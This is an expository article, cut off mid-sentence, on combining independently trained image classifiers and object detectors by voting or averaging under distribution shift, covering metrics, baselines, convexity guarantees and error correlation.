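# Voting and averaging over independently trained perception models under distribution shift

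## What is combined, what shifts, and what counts as an improvement

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat or truck, or tumour or no tumour. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. They compute a probability for each class and output the most probable one. An object detector draws a rectangular box around every object it finds, names the object's class and gives each box a confidence score. For a photo of a street, a detector might return eleven boxes, nine for cars and two for people, with scores from 0.3 to 0.98.

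An ensemble is a set of such models plus a rule that combines their outputs, typically a majority vote or an average. The individual models are its members. In the simplest recipe the members share one architecture (the layout of the network's layers), one set of training images and one training procedure. Only the random numbers differ: those that set the network's starting weights and those that shuffle the training images. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, study mostly ensembles of this kind and write the combined prediction as a plain mean,

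$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that member $i$ computes for image $x$, and $M$ is the number of members. Members can also differ in architecture, training data or training method. Nothing stops a team from averaging a network it trained itself with two that it downloaded.

Independently trained models exchange no information during training, so each can be trained on its own computer, which is a large part of the practical appeal. Their errors may still be statistically dependent. If every boat in the training photographs is on water, two networks trained separately may both fail to recognize a boat on a trailer.

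### Kinds of shift

Models are usually tested on images held back from the collected data, so the results are only informative about images of the same sort. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) defines distributional shift as a mismatch between the training data and the data a model encounters in testing or use, and notes that the assumption of no mismatch seldom holds in real applications. Source data come from the distribution the model learned from, and shifted data come from the changed one. The changes range from visually obvious to nearly invisible.

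Image corruptions are the easiest shifts to produce. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 types of algorithmic corruption to test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs widely used in classifier research. The types include noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. Each type has five levels of severity, for a total of 75 corruptions. Most have an everyday cause. For example, Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and motion blur when the camera moves quickly. Because the underlying photograph and its label stay the same, an experimenter knows exactly what changed and by how much.

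A re-collected test set can shift the data without corrupting the images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They returned to the photo site Flickr for images uploaded in a similar period and had crowd workers check the labels under the original instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Small choices in the cleaning step, such as how strictly to filter doubtful pictures, change how hard the test set is, even though the new images should in principle be interchangeable with the old ones.

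Shift can also come from a change of location. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. One consists of photographs from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. A classifier learns to tell 182 animal species apart in pictures from one group of cameras and is tested on pictures from cameras at other sites, where the light, angle, background and vegetation differ. The benchmark also includes a location shift for detectors, which learn to find wheat heads in overhead images of fields in some countries and are tested on fields in others.

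The weather can change while the task stays the same. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their bad-weather images come from a separate dataset, so the cameras and streets presumably changed too. The sensor can also change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, include a task that trains a classifier to grade breast density on mammograms from one scanner model and tests it on mammograms from other scanner models.

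Class frequencies can also change while each individual image still looks familiar. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier that a hospital trains in August on the previous year's chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray, so $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of images for a given diagnosis, stays fixed while $p(y)$, the frequency of each diagnosis, changes. A classifier trained when pneumonia was very rare will probably still miss ambiguous cases, so the true rate may well be above 5%.

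Real deployments mix these kinds of shift. Moving to a new camera trap changes both the scenery and which animals appear, and the chest X-ray task of Roschewitz and colleagues changes the scanner, the patient population and the frequency of disease all at once. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish more broadly between synthetic shifts, where existing images are deliberately altered, and natural shifts, where the images are unmodified. The distinction matters because, as Koh and colleagues warn, robustness to one shift need not transfer to another, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the shift.

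### Scores for classifiers and detectors

Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right. It doesn't depend on how confident the classifier was, so a wrong answer given with low confidence counts the same as one given with high confidence.

Two other scores use the probabilities, and lower is better for both. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class, averaged over the images. A probability of 0.9 on the true class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so a few confident errors can account for most of the total. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the ideal answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If a model gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and the first is correct, its Brier score on that image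 is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right: of all the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The common measure is expected calibration error. It sorts the $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

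$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the choice of bins affects the result. A well-calibrated classifier also may not be useful. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that assigns each class a probability of 10%, whatever the picture, is perfectly calibrated but right only one time in ten.

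Detectors need other scores because there is no fixed list of questions to get right or wrong. The scoring starts from intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the area they jointly cover. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width, their IoU is 0.5. A predicted box is a true positive if its IoU with a real object's box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, and a false positive otherwise. A second box on an object that already has one normally counts as a false positive too, which matters when several detectors report the same car.

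Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high. F1 can also be used for classifiers. The camera-trap task averages it over species, so that a rare species counts as much as a common one.

All three depend on the minimum confidence a box needs to be counted. Raising that threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) explains that average precision avoids the choice of a single threshold because the evaluator sweeps the threshold over its range, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of that area over the object classes. mAP50 is mAP computed at an IoU threshold of 0.5.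 A stricter convention, named after the COCO dataset, averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so boxes that fit tightly score higher.

### Better than what?

Whether a combination's good score on shifted data counts as an improvement depends on which of four alternatives it is compared with.

The average member is the mean of the members' individual scores, roughly what a user would get by picking a member at random. The source-chosen best model is the member with the highest score on source data. A user can identify it before deployment, so it is the natural baseline for anyone who has already trained several models and could keep just one. The oracle best model is the member with the highest score on the shifted data, and a user can't identify it without labels for those data. The last baseline is a single larger model, because three members take about three times the computation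 of one, in training and in use, and the same computation could have gone into one bigger network.

An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge. Three models, A, B and C, have these accuracies:

| | Source data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 64% |
| Model B | 91% | 70% |
| Model C | 90% | 54% |
| Average member | 91% | 62.7% |
| Combination of A, B and C | | 68% |

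On shifted data, the combination beats the average member by 5.3 points and model A, the source-chosen best, by 4 points, but it loses to model B, the oracle best, by 2 points. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could mislead its readers.

For a user who has only source data, the 4-point gain is the relevant number, because that user would have deployed A. Nothing in the source column suggests that B would do better. A user with a few hundred labelled images from the new conditions might identify B as the best model and run it alone, which would save two thirds of the computation. The 5.3-point gain over the average member matters least in practice, because few people choose a model at random and a single bad member such as C lowers the average, which makes the combination look better.

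The oracle comparison needs careful labelling. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) address the same problem for the choice of training settings in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They distinguish selection on held-out source data from selection on test-domain data, ask researchers to label oracle results as such, and do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark methods. It is still useful as an estimate of the best that choosing a single member could achieve, although the estimate is slightly too high because the highest of several scores on a small test set is partly due to luck.

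The table doesn't contain the data needed for the fourth comparison. Someone would have to train a model D with about three times the resources used for A and test it on the same shifted data. Even matching resources is imprecise, since the number of parameters, the arithmetic per image and the training time need not agree. Abe and colleagues matched performance instead, comparing an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network of about the same accuracy. That is a fair test of whether ensembles have special properties, but it does not show which option needs fewer resources.

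### Effective robustness

Beating model A does not show whether combining the models helped with the shift in particular or just produced a classifier that is better everywhere.

The obvious way to find out is to look at the drop from source to shifted accuracy, and it is common to call the model with the smaller drop more robust. Taori and colleagues give a hypothetical pair to show why accuracy under shift and robustness can come apart. One model goes from 80% to 75%, another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, yet it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Source accuracy confuses the comparison, and their remedy is to take it out. They plot many ordinary single models, with source accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. The points tend to lie close to a line, and the line gives a predicted shifted accuracy $\beta$ for any source accuracy.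 Effective robustness is what remains:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}(f)\bigr).$$

In the invented example, a line fitted to many other single models predicts 64% accuracy on shifted data for a source accuracy of 92%, and 68% for a source accuracy of 93%. The combination of A, B and C scores 93% on source data and 68% on shifted data. This is exactly what the line predicts for a single model with the same source accuracy, so the combination's effective robustness is zero. The combination gains 4 points over A on shifted data, but a better single model would have brought the same gain. If the combination had scored only 92% on source data, the line would have predicted 64% on shifted data, and the combination's effective robustness would have been 4 points.

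Researchers usually fit the line after a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ and stretches the scale near 100%. On this scale, the one-point gain on source data and the four-point gain on shifted data are similar in size, since going from 92% to 93% removes an eighth of the remaining errors and going from 64% to 68% removes a ninth. On the same line, a source accuracy of 91% corresponds to a shifted accuracy of about 60%. Model B has 91% on source data but 70% on shifted data, so its effective robustness is about 10 points, far more than the combination's.

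Zero effective robustness is therefore no reason to reject a method. Abe and colleagues report that ensembles whose members differ only in their random seed have none, but these ensembles may still be worth using. High effective robustness isn't enough to recommend a method either, because a change to a model could raise $\rho$ while lowering both standard and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of a model with the change minus that of the same model without it. They want a useful method to be positive on both measures.

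Effective robustness also depends on which models are used to fit the line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits one line to models trained on ImageNet and another to models trained on YFCC, a different image collection. The two lines differ, so a model can be above one and on the other. An ensemble that mixes members from both collections has no obviously correct line, so any figure for its effective robustness needs a note on which line the researchers used.

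## How a vote and an average turn several predictions into one

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z_k$ into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

An ensemble can combine its members' logits, their probabilities, or just the classes they chose. Li, Cheng and Gu (2026), in *StableTTA*, give a formula for each rule. With $M$ members, where $\hat y^{(i)}$ is the class that member $i$ ranks first, the formulas are

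$$\text{majority vote:}\qquad \hat y = \arg\max_k \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat y^{(i)} = k]$$

$$\text{probability averaging:}\qquad \hat y = \arg\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_k^{(i)}$$

$$\text{logit averaging:}\qquad \hat y = \arg\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_k^{(i)}$$

Here $\arg\max_k$ means the class with the largest value, and $\mathbf{1}[\hat y^{(i)} = k]$ is 1 if member $i$ chose class $k$ and 0 otherwise. The vote formula returns the class with the most votes, even if that is less than half of them. *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* (2020) calls this plurality voting and reserves "majority" for a class with more than half of the votes, but many papers use "majority vote" for both.

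Averaging logits ranks the classes in the same order as the geometric mean of their predicted probabilities, $\bigl(\prod_i p_k^{(i)}\bigr)^{1/M}$, because each member's logit for a class equals the logarithm of that class's probability plus a constant that is the same for every class. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) contains the derivation. A geometric mean drops towards zero if any factor does, so a single member that gives a class almost no probability can nearly rule it out.

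Papers differ on which average is standard. Abe and colleagues remark that averaging probabilities is far more common, while *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) defines a deep ensemble by the average of the logits. Two papers that report results for "an ensemble" of the same networks may therefore have used different rules.

### Condorcet's calculation

The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) state it in *When are ensembles really effective?*, each additional juror makes the majority more likely to be right if every juror is right independently with the same probability $p > 1/2$.

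For five classifiers and two classes, the vote is right if at least three members are. The probability of that is

$$10\,p^3(1-p)^2 + 5\,p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

With a member accuracy of 0.70, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the vote is right with probability 0.837. With a member accuracy of 0.40, the same formula gives 0.317. When a shift lowers every member's accuracy by 30 points, from 0.70 to 0.40, the vote's accuracy therefore falls by 52 points. The vote loses more because voting raises accuracy when member accuracy is above one half and lowers it when member accuracy is below one half.

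The steady improvement from adding members holds only for odd numbers of members, which Condorcet already knew, as Mattei and Garreau (2023) point out in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*. Three members with an accuracy of 0.70 each produce a vote accuracy of 0.784. Adding a fourth lowers that to 0.652 if ties count as errors. If a coin toss breaks ties, the accuracy is 0.784, the same as with three members.

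A more serious problem is that $p$ applies to a single image, and a test-set accuracy of 70% can average over images of very different difficulty. Suppose a newly trained member has a 95% chance of being right on each image in the easy half of a test set and a 45% chance on each image in the hard half. The members still average 70%, and they still err independently on any given image. A vote of five is right on 99.9% of the easy images and 40.7% of the hard ones, or 70.3% overall. Almost all of Condorcet's gain has disappeared, even though the members' average accuracy and the independence of their training are unchanged.

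Mattei and Garreau prove a general version of this for averaged predictions, under some regularity conditions. As the ensemble grows, its expected error on an image eventually falls if the prediction it converges to is correct, and eventually rises if that prediction gives the true class the lowest score. They illustrate this with a network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin lesions. Its predictions vary because dropout randomly switches off parts of the network each time. As they averaged more of these predictions, accuracy improved on the images where the limiting prediction was right and worsened on the rest, with no clear trend over the whole test set. The effect of adding networks under shift therefore depends on how many images move from the first group to the second. If most training runs produce a network that fails to recognize the boat on its trailer, adding networks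 will make the ensemble more likely to fail on it too.

### More than two classes

When each member is right less than half the time, the two-class calculation underestimates the vote's accuracy on tasks with many classes if the wrong votes scatter. Suppose there are ten classes and five independent members, each with a 40% chance of being right and equally likely to pick any of the nine wrong classes when it errs. Two votes for the true class are often enough to win, because the other three usually go to three different classes. With ties broken at random, the vote is right 63% of the time, against 40% for a single member. If all the errors go to the same wrong class instead, the two-class calculation applies and the vote is right only 32% of the time.

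In a very large vote, the true class wins if each vote is more likely to go to it than to any other class, even if that probability is far below one half. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, an accuracy of 11% would be enough. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the result for a correct answer compared with an incorrect one. The paper studies repeated answers from a language model, but its proof uses only the law of large numbers, so it also applies to classifiers whose votes on an image are independent draws.

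Errors on shifted images are unlikely to scatter across many classes. A husky in snow will attract wrong votes for wolf rather than teapot. *MLLM-Routed Heterogeneous Ensembles for Robust Cross-Dataset Image Classification* (2026), which has a multimodal language model pick the right expert classifier for each image, argues against equal votes because experts outside their own domain may share biases and confidently agree on the same wrong class. This is a reason to doubt equal votes, not a measurement of how often they fail. A user needs to know how often the most popular wrong class gets more votes than the true one, which accuracy alone does not show.

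### When errors coincide

Members' errors can also overlap in ways that make a vote worse than any of its members. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) gives an example with three classifiers, each with a 10% error rate. Suppose that out of 100 images, models A and B are both wrong on five, A and C on another five, and B and C on five more. Each model is wrong on ten images, but on fifteen images two of the three are wrong. If those two choose the same wrong class each time, as they must when there are only two classes, the vote is wrong on all fifteen.

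The same three error rates are compatible with very different results:

| How the three models' errors fall | Error rate of the vote |
|---|---|
| Never two on the same image | 0% |
| Statistically independent | 2.8% |
| All three always on the same images | 10% |
| Always exactly two on the same image | 15% |

The vote's error rate can never exceed twice the members' average error rate, on any data and however the members' errors depend on one another. A class with more than half of the votes always wins, so whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the $M$ members must be wrong too. Each error of the vote therefore requires at least $M/2$ errors by individual members. If the members' average error rate is $e$, they make $MeN$ errors in total on $N$ images, so the vote makes at most $2eN$ errors.

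For an odd number of members $M$ with an average error rate $e$ below one half, Bax computes the exact maximum error rate of a majority vote as $2e\bigl(1-\frac{1}{M+1}\bigr)$. If the average error is 10%, the maximum is 15% with three members and 16.7% with five, and it approaches 20% as the ensemble grows. The vote reaches this maximum only if the wrong side wins by one vote every time it wins and gets no votes otherwise. Theisen and colleagues call such ensembles pathological and give a mild condition, competence, under which a vote is never worse than the average member.

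Milder cases occur with real networks. *Logifold* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 ensemble of six simple networks, with an average accuracy of 56.5%, and one much better network, with 86.0%. The seven networks have an average accuracy of 60.7%, while the majority vote reaches 58.7% and averaging their predictions reaches 62.6%, still more than 23 points below the best network. The test images were not shifted, but a shift that severely degraded six of seven good models would leave a similar ensemble, and neither equal-weight rule could make up for the six weak models.

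### What averaging guarantees

Probability averaging comes with a guarantee that voting lacks: its log loss and Brier score are never worse than those of the average member.

The reason is convexity. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The log loss, $-\ln p$, is such a function of the probability $p$ given to the true class. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values, so

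$$-\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p^{(i)}\Bigr) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \bigl(-\ln p^{(i)}\bigr).$$

If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69.

For the Brier score, the size of the gain has a simple formula too. Let $f_i$ be the list of probabilities from member $i$, $\bar f$ the average of these lists, and $t$ the ideal answer. Expanding the squares gives

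$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert f_i - t\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert \bar f - t\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert f_i - \bar f\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the average member's score, and the first term on the right is the ensemble's. The last term is the variance of the members' predictions, which cannot be negative. The gain from averaging therefore equals this variance, as Abe and colleagues note. In the two-class example with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the members' Brier scores average 0.82, the ensemble scores 0.50, and the variance is the difference, 0.32.

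Both derivations apply to each image separately. They assume nothing about where the image came from, how accurate the members are, or whether their errors are independent, so the guarantee holds on any dataset, including a shifted one. An ensemble's log loss under shift is therefore certain to beat the average member's, and a paper that reports this comparison is informative only if it gives the size of the gain.

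Mattei and Garreau extend the argument to ensembles of different sizes. On average, removing a random member cannot improve a convex loss and can make it worse. If the members are independent draws from the same training recipe, the expected Brier score is a fixed limit plus $V/M$, where $V$ is the variance of a single member's prediction and $M$ is the number of members. Five members therefore give 80% of the improvement over a single member that infinitely many would. The members need to differ, however. Adding an exact copy of one of two members cannot improve the expected loss and can make it worse, because it gives that member more weight in the average.

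The guarantee holds for logit averaging on log loss but not on the Brier score. Log loss is also convex in the logits, so logit averaging never has a higher log loss than its members have on average. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) identifies the normalised geometric mean, which is equivalent to logit averaging, as the natural combination rule for this loss. The Brier score is not convex in the logits, so logit averaging can have a higher Brier score than its members have on average.

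Neither kind of averaging is guaranteed to do as well as the best member. In the example above, the better model has a log loss of 0.11 and the ensemble 0.69. For accuracy, the ensemble isn't guaranteed to match even the members' average, because accuracy jumps from right to wrong when another class takes the lead, and a function with such a jump isn't convex. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* shows that under this score, whether disagreement helps or hurts depends on the true label, for every combination rule, so a user can't tell which it does from the members' outputs alone.

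### Where the rules disagree

Averaging can pick a class that no member ranked first. Suppose one model gives wolf, dog and fox the probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and another gives them 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45. The vote is a tie between wolf and fox. The averages are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, so dog wins. Dog is a sensible compromise if the probabilities are well calibrated, since each model gave it a probability only 0.05 below that of its top class. Li and colleagues construct a case with three models in which voting, probability averaging and logit averaging pick three different classes.

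A two-class case shows the danger of averaging. Three models give the true class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01:

| | Probability of true class | Decision | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | | right two times in three | 1.88 | 0.87 |
| Majority vote | | right | | |
| Probability averaging | 0.40 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Logit averaging | 0.22 | wrong | 1.51 | 1.21 |

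Two models are right with mild confidence and one is wrong with extreme confidence, so both averages are wrong. The table also shows that logit averaging can have a worse Brier score than the average member, here 1.21 against 0.87. If a whole test set consisted of such images, and each model were the extremely confident one on a third of them, each model would be right on two thirds of the images, the vote on all of them, and probability averaging on none. Yet the log loss of probability averaging would still be less than half the average member's.

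Averaging can also be right when voting is wrong. If three models assign the true class probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, the vote is wrong, but the average, 0.62, gives the right answer. Averaging helps here because the most confident model is correct, and voting ignores confidence.

The better rule therefore depends on whether the more confident members are the ones that are right, and distribution shift tends to weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. A network that has never seen fog may still give a wrong class a probability of 0.99. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested an averaged ensemble of ResNet-18 networks, a common image architecture, on CIFAR-10 and on the most severe level of its corrupted version. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5%, and the expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.206, which means the ensemble's stated confidence on the corrupted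 images differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

Overconfidence hurts averaging when some members are more overconfident than others, but not when all are equally overconfident. If every member gives its top class a probability close to 1, averaging the probabilities amounts to a majority vote. Ju, Bibaut and van der Laan (2017), in *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, added an overconfident network with 86.8% accuracy to an ensemble of better ones and tested it on unshifted CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell from 94.55% to 89.74% with probability averaging and from 94.56% to 92.23% with logit averaging, but only from 94.33% to 94.13% with voting.

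The size of that drop is somewhat suspect. On the five example images that Ju and colleagues list, two of the other networks gave the true class a probability of about 0.23 every time. With ten classes, softmax returns 0.232 for a class whose input is 1 when the other nine inputs are 0. The outputs of these networks had probably gone through softmax twice, which flattened them and gave the newly added network far more influence on the average. The experiment still shows clearly what a large mismatch in confidence does to an average, but it is a poor guide to how large the mismatch usually is.

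One remedy is to calibrate each member before averaging by dividing its logits by a temperature, a constant chosen to minimise its loss on held-out data. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) tested this with sound and image models. Averaging raw probabilities gave the lowest accuracy, and calibrating first closed part of the gap to averaging logits, which was the most accurate method at every ensemble size. The data involved no distribution shift, however, and a temperature fitted on source data may be badly wrong on shifted data. The error may also differ between members.

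*HEDGE* (2026), a system of five models for detecting AI-generated images, combines logits for a related reason. Softmax squeezes large differences between logits into probabilities near 0 or 1, which can hide how much the models disagree. But the squeezing also limits the effect of one badly wrong model, because each of $M$ models can shift the average probability by at most $1/M$. If two models give the true class 0.8 and a third gives it one in a million, averaging probabilities gives 0.53, which is still right. Averaging logits has no such limit and gives 0.02.

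### Voting against averaging on real images

On unshifted images, averaging is usually slightly more accurate than voting when the members are about equally good. Ju and colleagues trained four copies of a small 8-layer network with different random seeds. The best copy reached 88.2%, the vote 90.0% and probability averaging 90.7%. With four 110-layer networks, the vote reached 95.1% and averaging 95.4%. Voting was less affected by one overconfident member, but many weak members hurt it more than they hurt averaging. When Ju and colleagues added five undertrained networks of about 83% accuracy to a handful of good ones, averaging fell from 94.6% to 90.1% and the vote from 94.3% to 87.2%.

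Voting and averaging have each done better in studies of adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker computes to fool a classifier. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports that a majority vote withstands such attacks better than a sum of logits. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) measures the average size of perturbation against which a prediction is provably safe. Voting scored slightly lower on this measure, at 0.529 against 0.541 for averaged logits and 0.540 for averaged probabilities. Neither result transfers easily to fog or a new camera, because those changes are not designed to fool the classifier.

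*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) is the most recent direct comparison under a natural shift. It evaluates classifiers of brain tumours in MRI scans, developed on a public Kaggle collection, on 1,675 scans from a different collection that are not near-duplicates of the Kaggle images. The majority vote and the simple average both scored 94.99%, equal to the oracle best model. Both also had the highest balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally, at 95.9% to 96.0%. A weighted average fitted on source data had put most of its weight on one model that failed on the new scans, and it scored only 78.3%.

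This is about as good a result as one could hope for from equal-weight combinations, but it does little to settle the choice between voting and averaging. The vote's accuracy was only 0.45 points lower than on the internal test set, so the new scans can't have contained many images on which most members were wrong, or on which a confident minority could have swung the average. The 95% confidence interval for the vote's accuracy runs from 93.9% to 96.0%. A harsher shift, with members that fail at different rates and with different degrees of confidence, would test the two rules much better.

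## How often separately trained models make the same mistakes

Whether a vote helps depends heavily on how often its members are wrong on the same images. The usual measure is error correlation. Write 1 for every image that a model gets wrong and 0 for every image it gets right, do the same for a second model, and take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation $c$ between the two lists. If both models have error rate $e$, and both are wrong on a share $J$ of the images, then

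$$c = \frac{J - e^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

Two models with 10% error rates would both be wrong on 1% of images if their errors were independent. They would both be wrong on 5.5% at $c = 0.5$ and on 10% at $c = 1$.

Some papers report error consistency instead. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images for models trained on web-scale data, explains that it is computed by taking how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong, subtracting the agreement expected by chance, and dividing by the largest possible excess over chance. For two models with the same error rate, error consistency equals $c$.

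### Why separate training does not separate the errors

Models' errors can be correlated just because the same images are hard for all of them, even if the models share nothing else. In the earlier test set, each member has a 5% chance of being wrong on an image in the easy half and a 55% chance on one in the hard half. The members err independently on any single image. Over the whole set, though, two members are both wrong on $(0.05^2 + 0.55^2)/2 = 15.25\%$ of the images, compared with 9% if their errors were independent over the set, which gives an error correlation of 0.30.

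Theisen and colleagues use the general identity behind this. Let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on a given image. The average of $W^2$ over the images equals the probability that two randomly drawn members are both wrong. For members from one training recipe it follows that

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{e(1-e)},$$

so the correlation is zero only if every image is equally hard.

Shared training data add to this, as with the boat on a trailer, because changing the random seed does not fill a gap in the data. Shared labels also produce shared errors. If annotators confused two bird species in the training set, every network learns the confusion, and if a test label is wrong, every network that recognises the object correctly is marked wrong. Many teams also adapt a network that someone else has already trained on a large collection (pretraining). Two classifiers adapted from the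 same network may fail on the same inputs.

Models can even give the same wrong answer. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 benchmark questions on which three separately trained vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, gave the same wrong answer with high confidence while making little use of the picture. These questions were found by searching for such shared errors, so they don't show how common the problem is.

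### The effective number of votes

A simple formula translates correlation into a number of independent votes. Let each of $M$ members have error variance $v = e(1-e)$, and let every pair have correlation $c$. The share of members that are wrong is an average of $M$ zeros and ones. Its variance contains $M$ terms of size $v$ and $M(M-1)$ terms of size $cv$, all divided by $M^2$:

$$\frac{Mv + M(M-1)cv}{M^2} = \frac{v}{M}\bigl[1 + (M-1)c\bigr].$$

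For independent members the variance would be $v/M$. The effective number of votes is the number of independent members that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)c}.$$

Five members with correlation $c = 0.5$ are equivalent to $5/3 = 1.67$ independent votes. As the number of members $M$ grows, this equivalent approaches $1/c$, so at $c = 0.5$ it never exceeds 2.

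| Error correlation | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.43 |

It is tempting to read the table as a forecast of accuracy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), on teams of language models, does something close to that. It treats the number of correct votes as normally distributed, so that for two classes and member accuracy $p$ the vote is right with probability of about

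$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{p - 1/2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/M_{\text{eff}}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Five members with an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.5 come out at 71%, so the vote looks almost worthless.

The true figure can be well above or below that. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), a theoretical treatment of voting agents, points out that the gain depends on how often the count crosses the majority threshold, which the variance does not determine. Its example has all members copy one common answer with probability $c$ and answer independently otherwise. An invented alternative has the same accuracy and the same correlation, but puts all the errors on hard images:

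| How the errors overlap (two classes, $c = 0.5$) | One member | Vote of five | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members give one common answer on half the images and err independently on the rest | 70% | 76.8% | 85% |
| Each member has a 65% chance of error on 46% of the images and never errs elsewhere | 70% | 64.7% | 53.8% |

Voting helps a good deal with the first kind of overlap but does harm with the second, and adding members increases that harm. *Odds Law* (2026), which studies committees of problem solvers, proves in general that with unlimited members, the vote's error rate equals the share of cases in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. In the second row of the table, that share is the 46% of images that are hard. The effective number of votes is therefore a good warning against counting ten similar networks as ten opinions, but it predicts the vote's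 accuracy poorly.

### Disagreement compared with error

Theisen and colleagues look for a better predictor in the rate at which members disagree. They measure the benefit of voting relative to the average member, which they call the ensemble improvement rate:

$$\mathrm{EIR} = \frac{\text{average member's error} - \text{vote's error}}{\text{average member's error}}.$$

If the members' average error rate is 20% and the vote's is 15%, the EIR is 0.25. The proposed predictor of the EIR is the disagreement-error ratio (DER), which is the expected disagreement rate $D$ between two randomly drawn members divided by the members' average error rate $e$. Because the same member can be drawn twice, $D$ for an ensemble of five is four fifths of the average disagreement between different members.

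The EIR cannot exceed the DER. A vote can be right where a member is wrong only if they disagree. Because the vote returns the class with the most votes, a random member disagrees with it no more often than with another random member. The vote's error rate is therefore at least $e - D$, for any ensemble on any data.

A guarantee that the vote helps needs more. Theisen and colleagues call an ensemble competent if, for every $t$ between 0 and 1/2,

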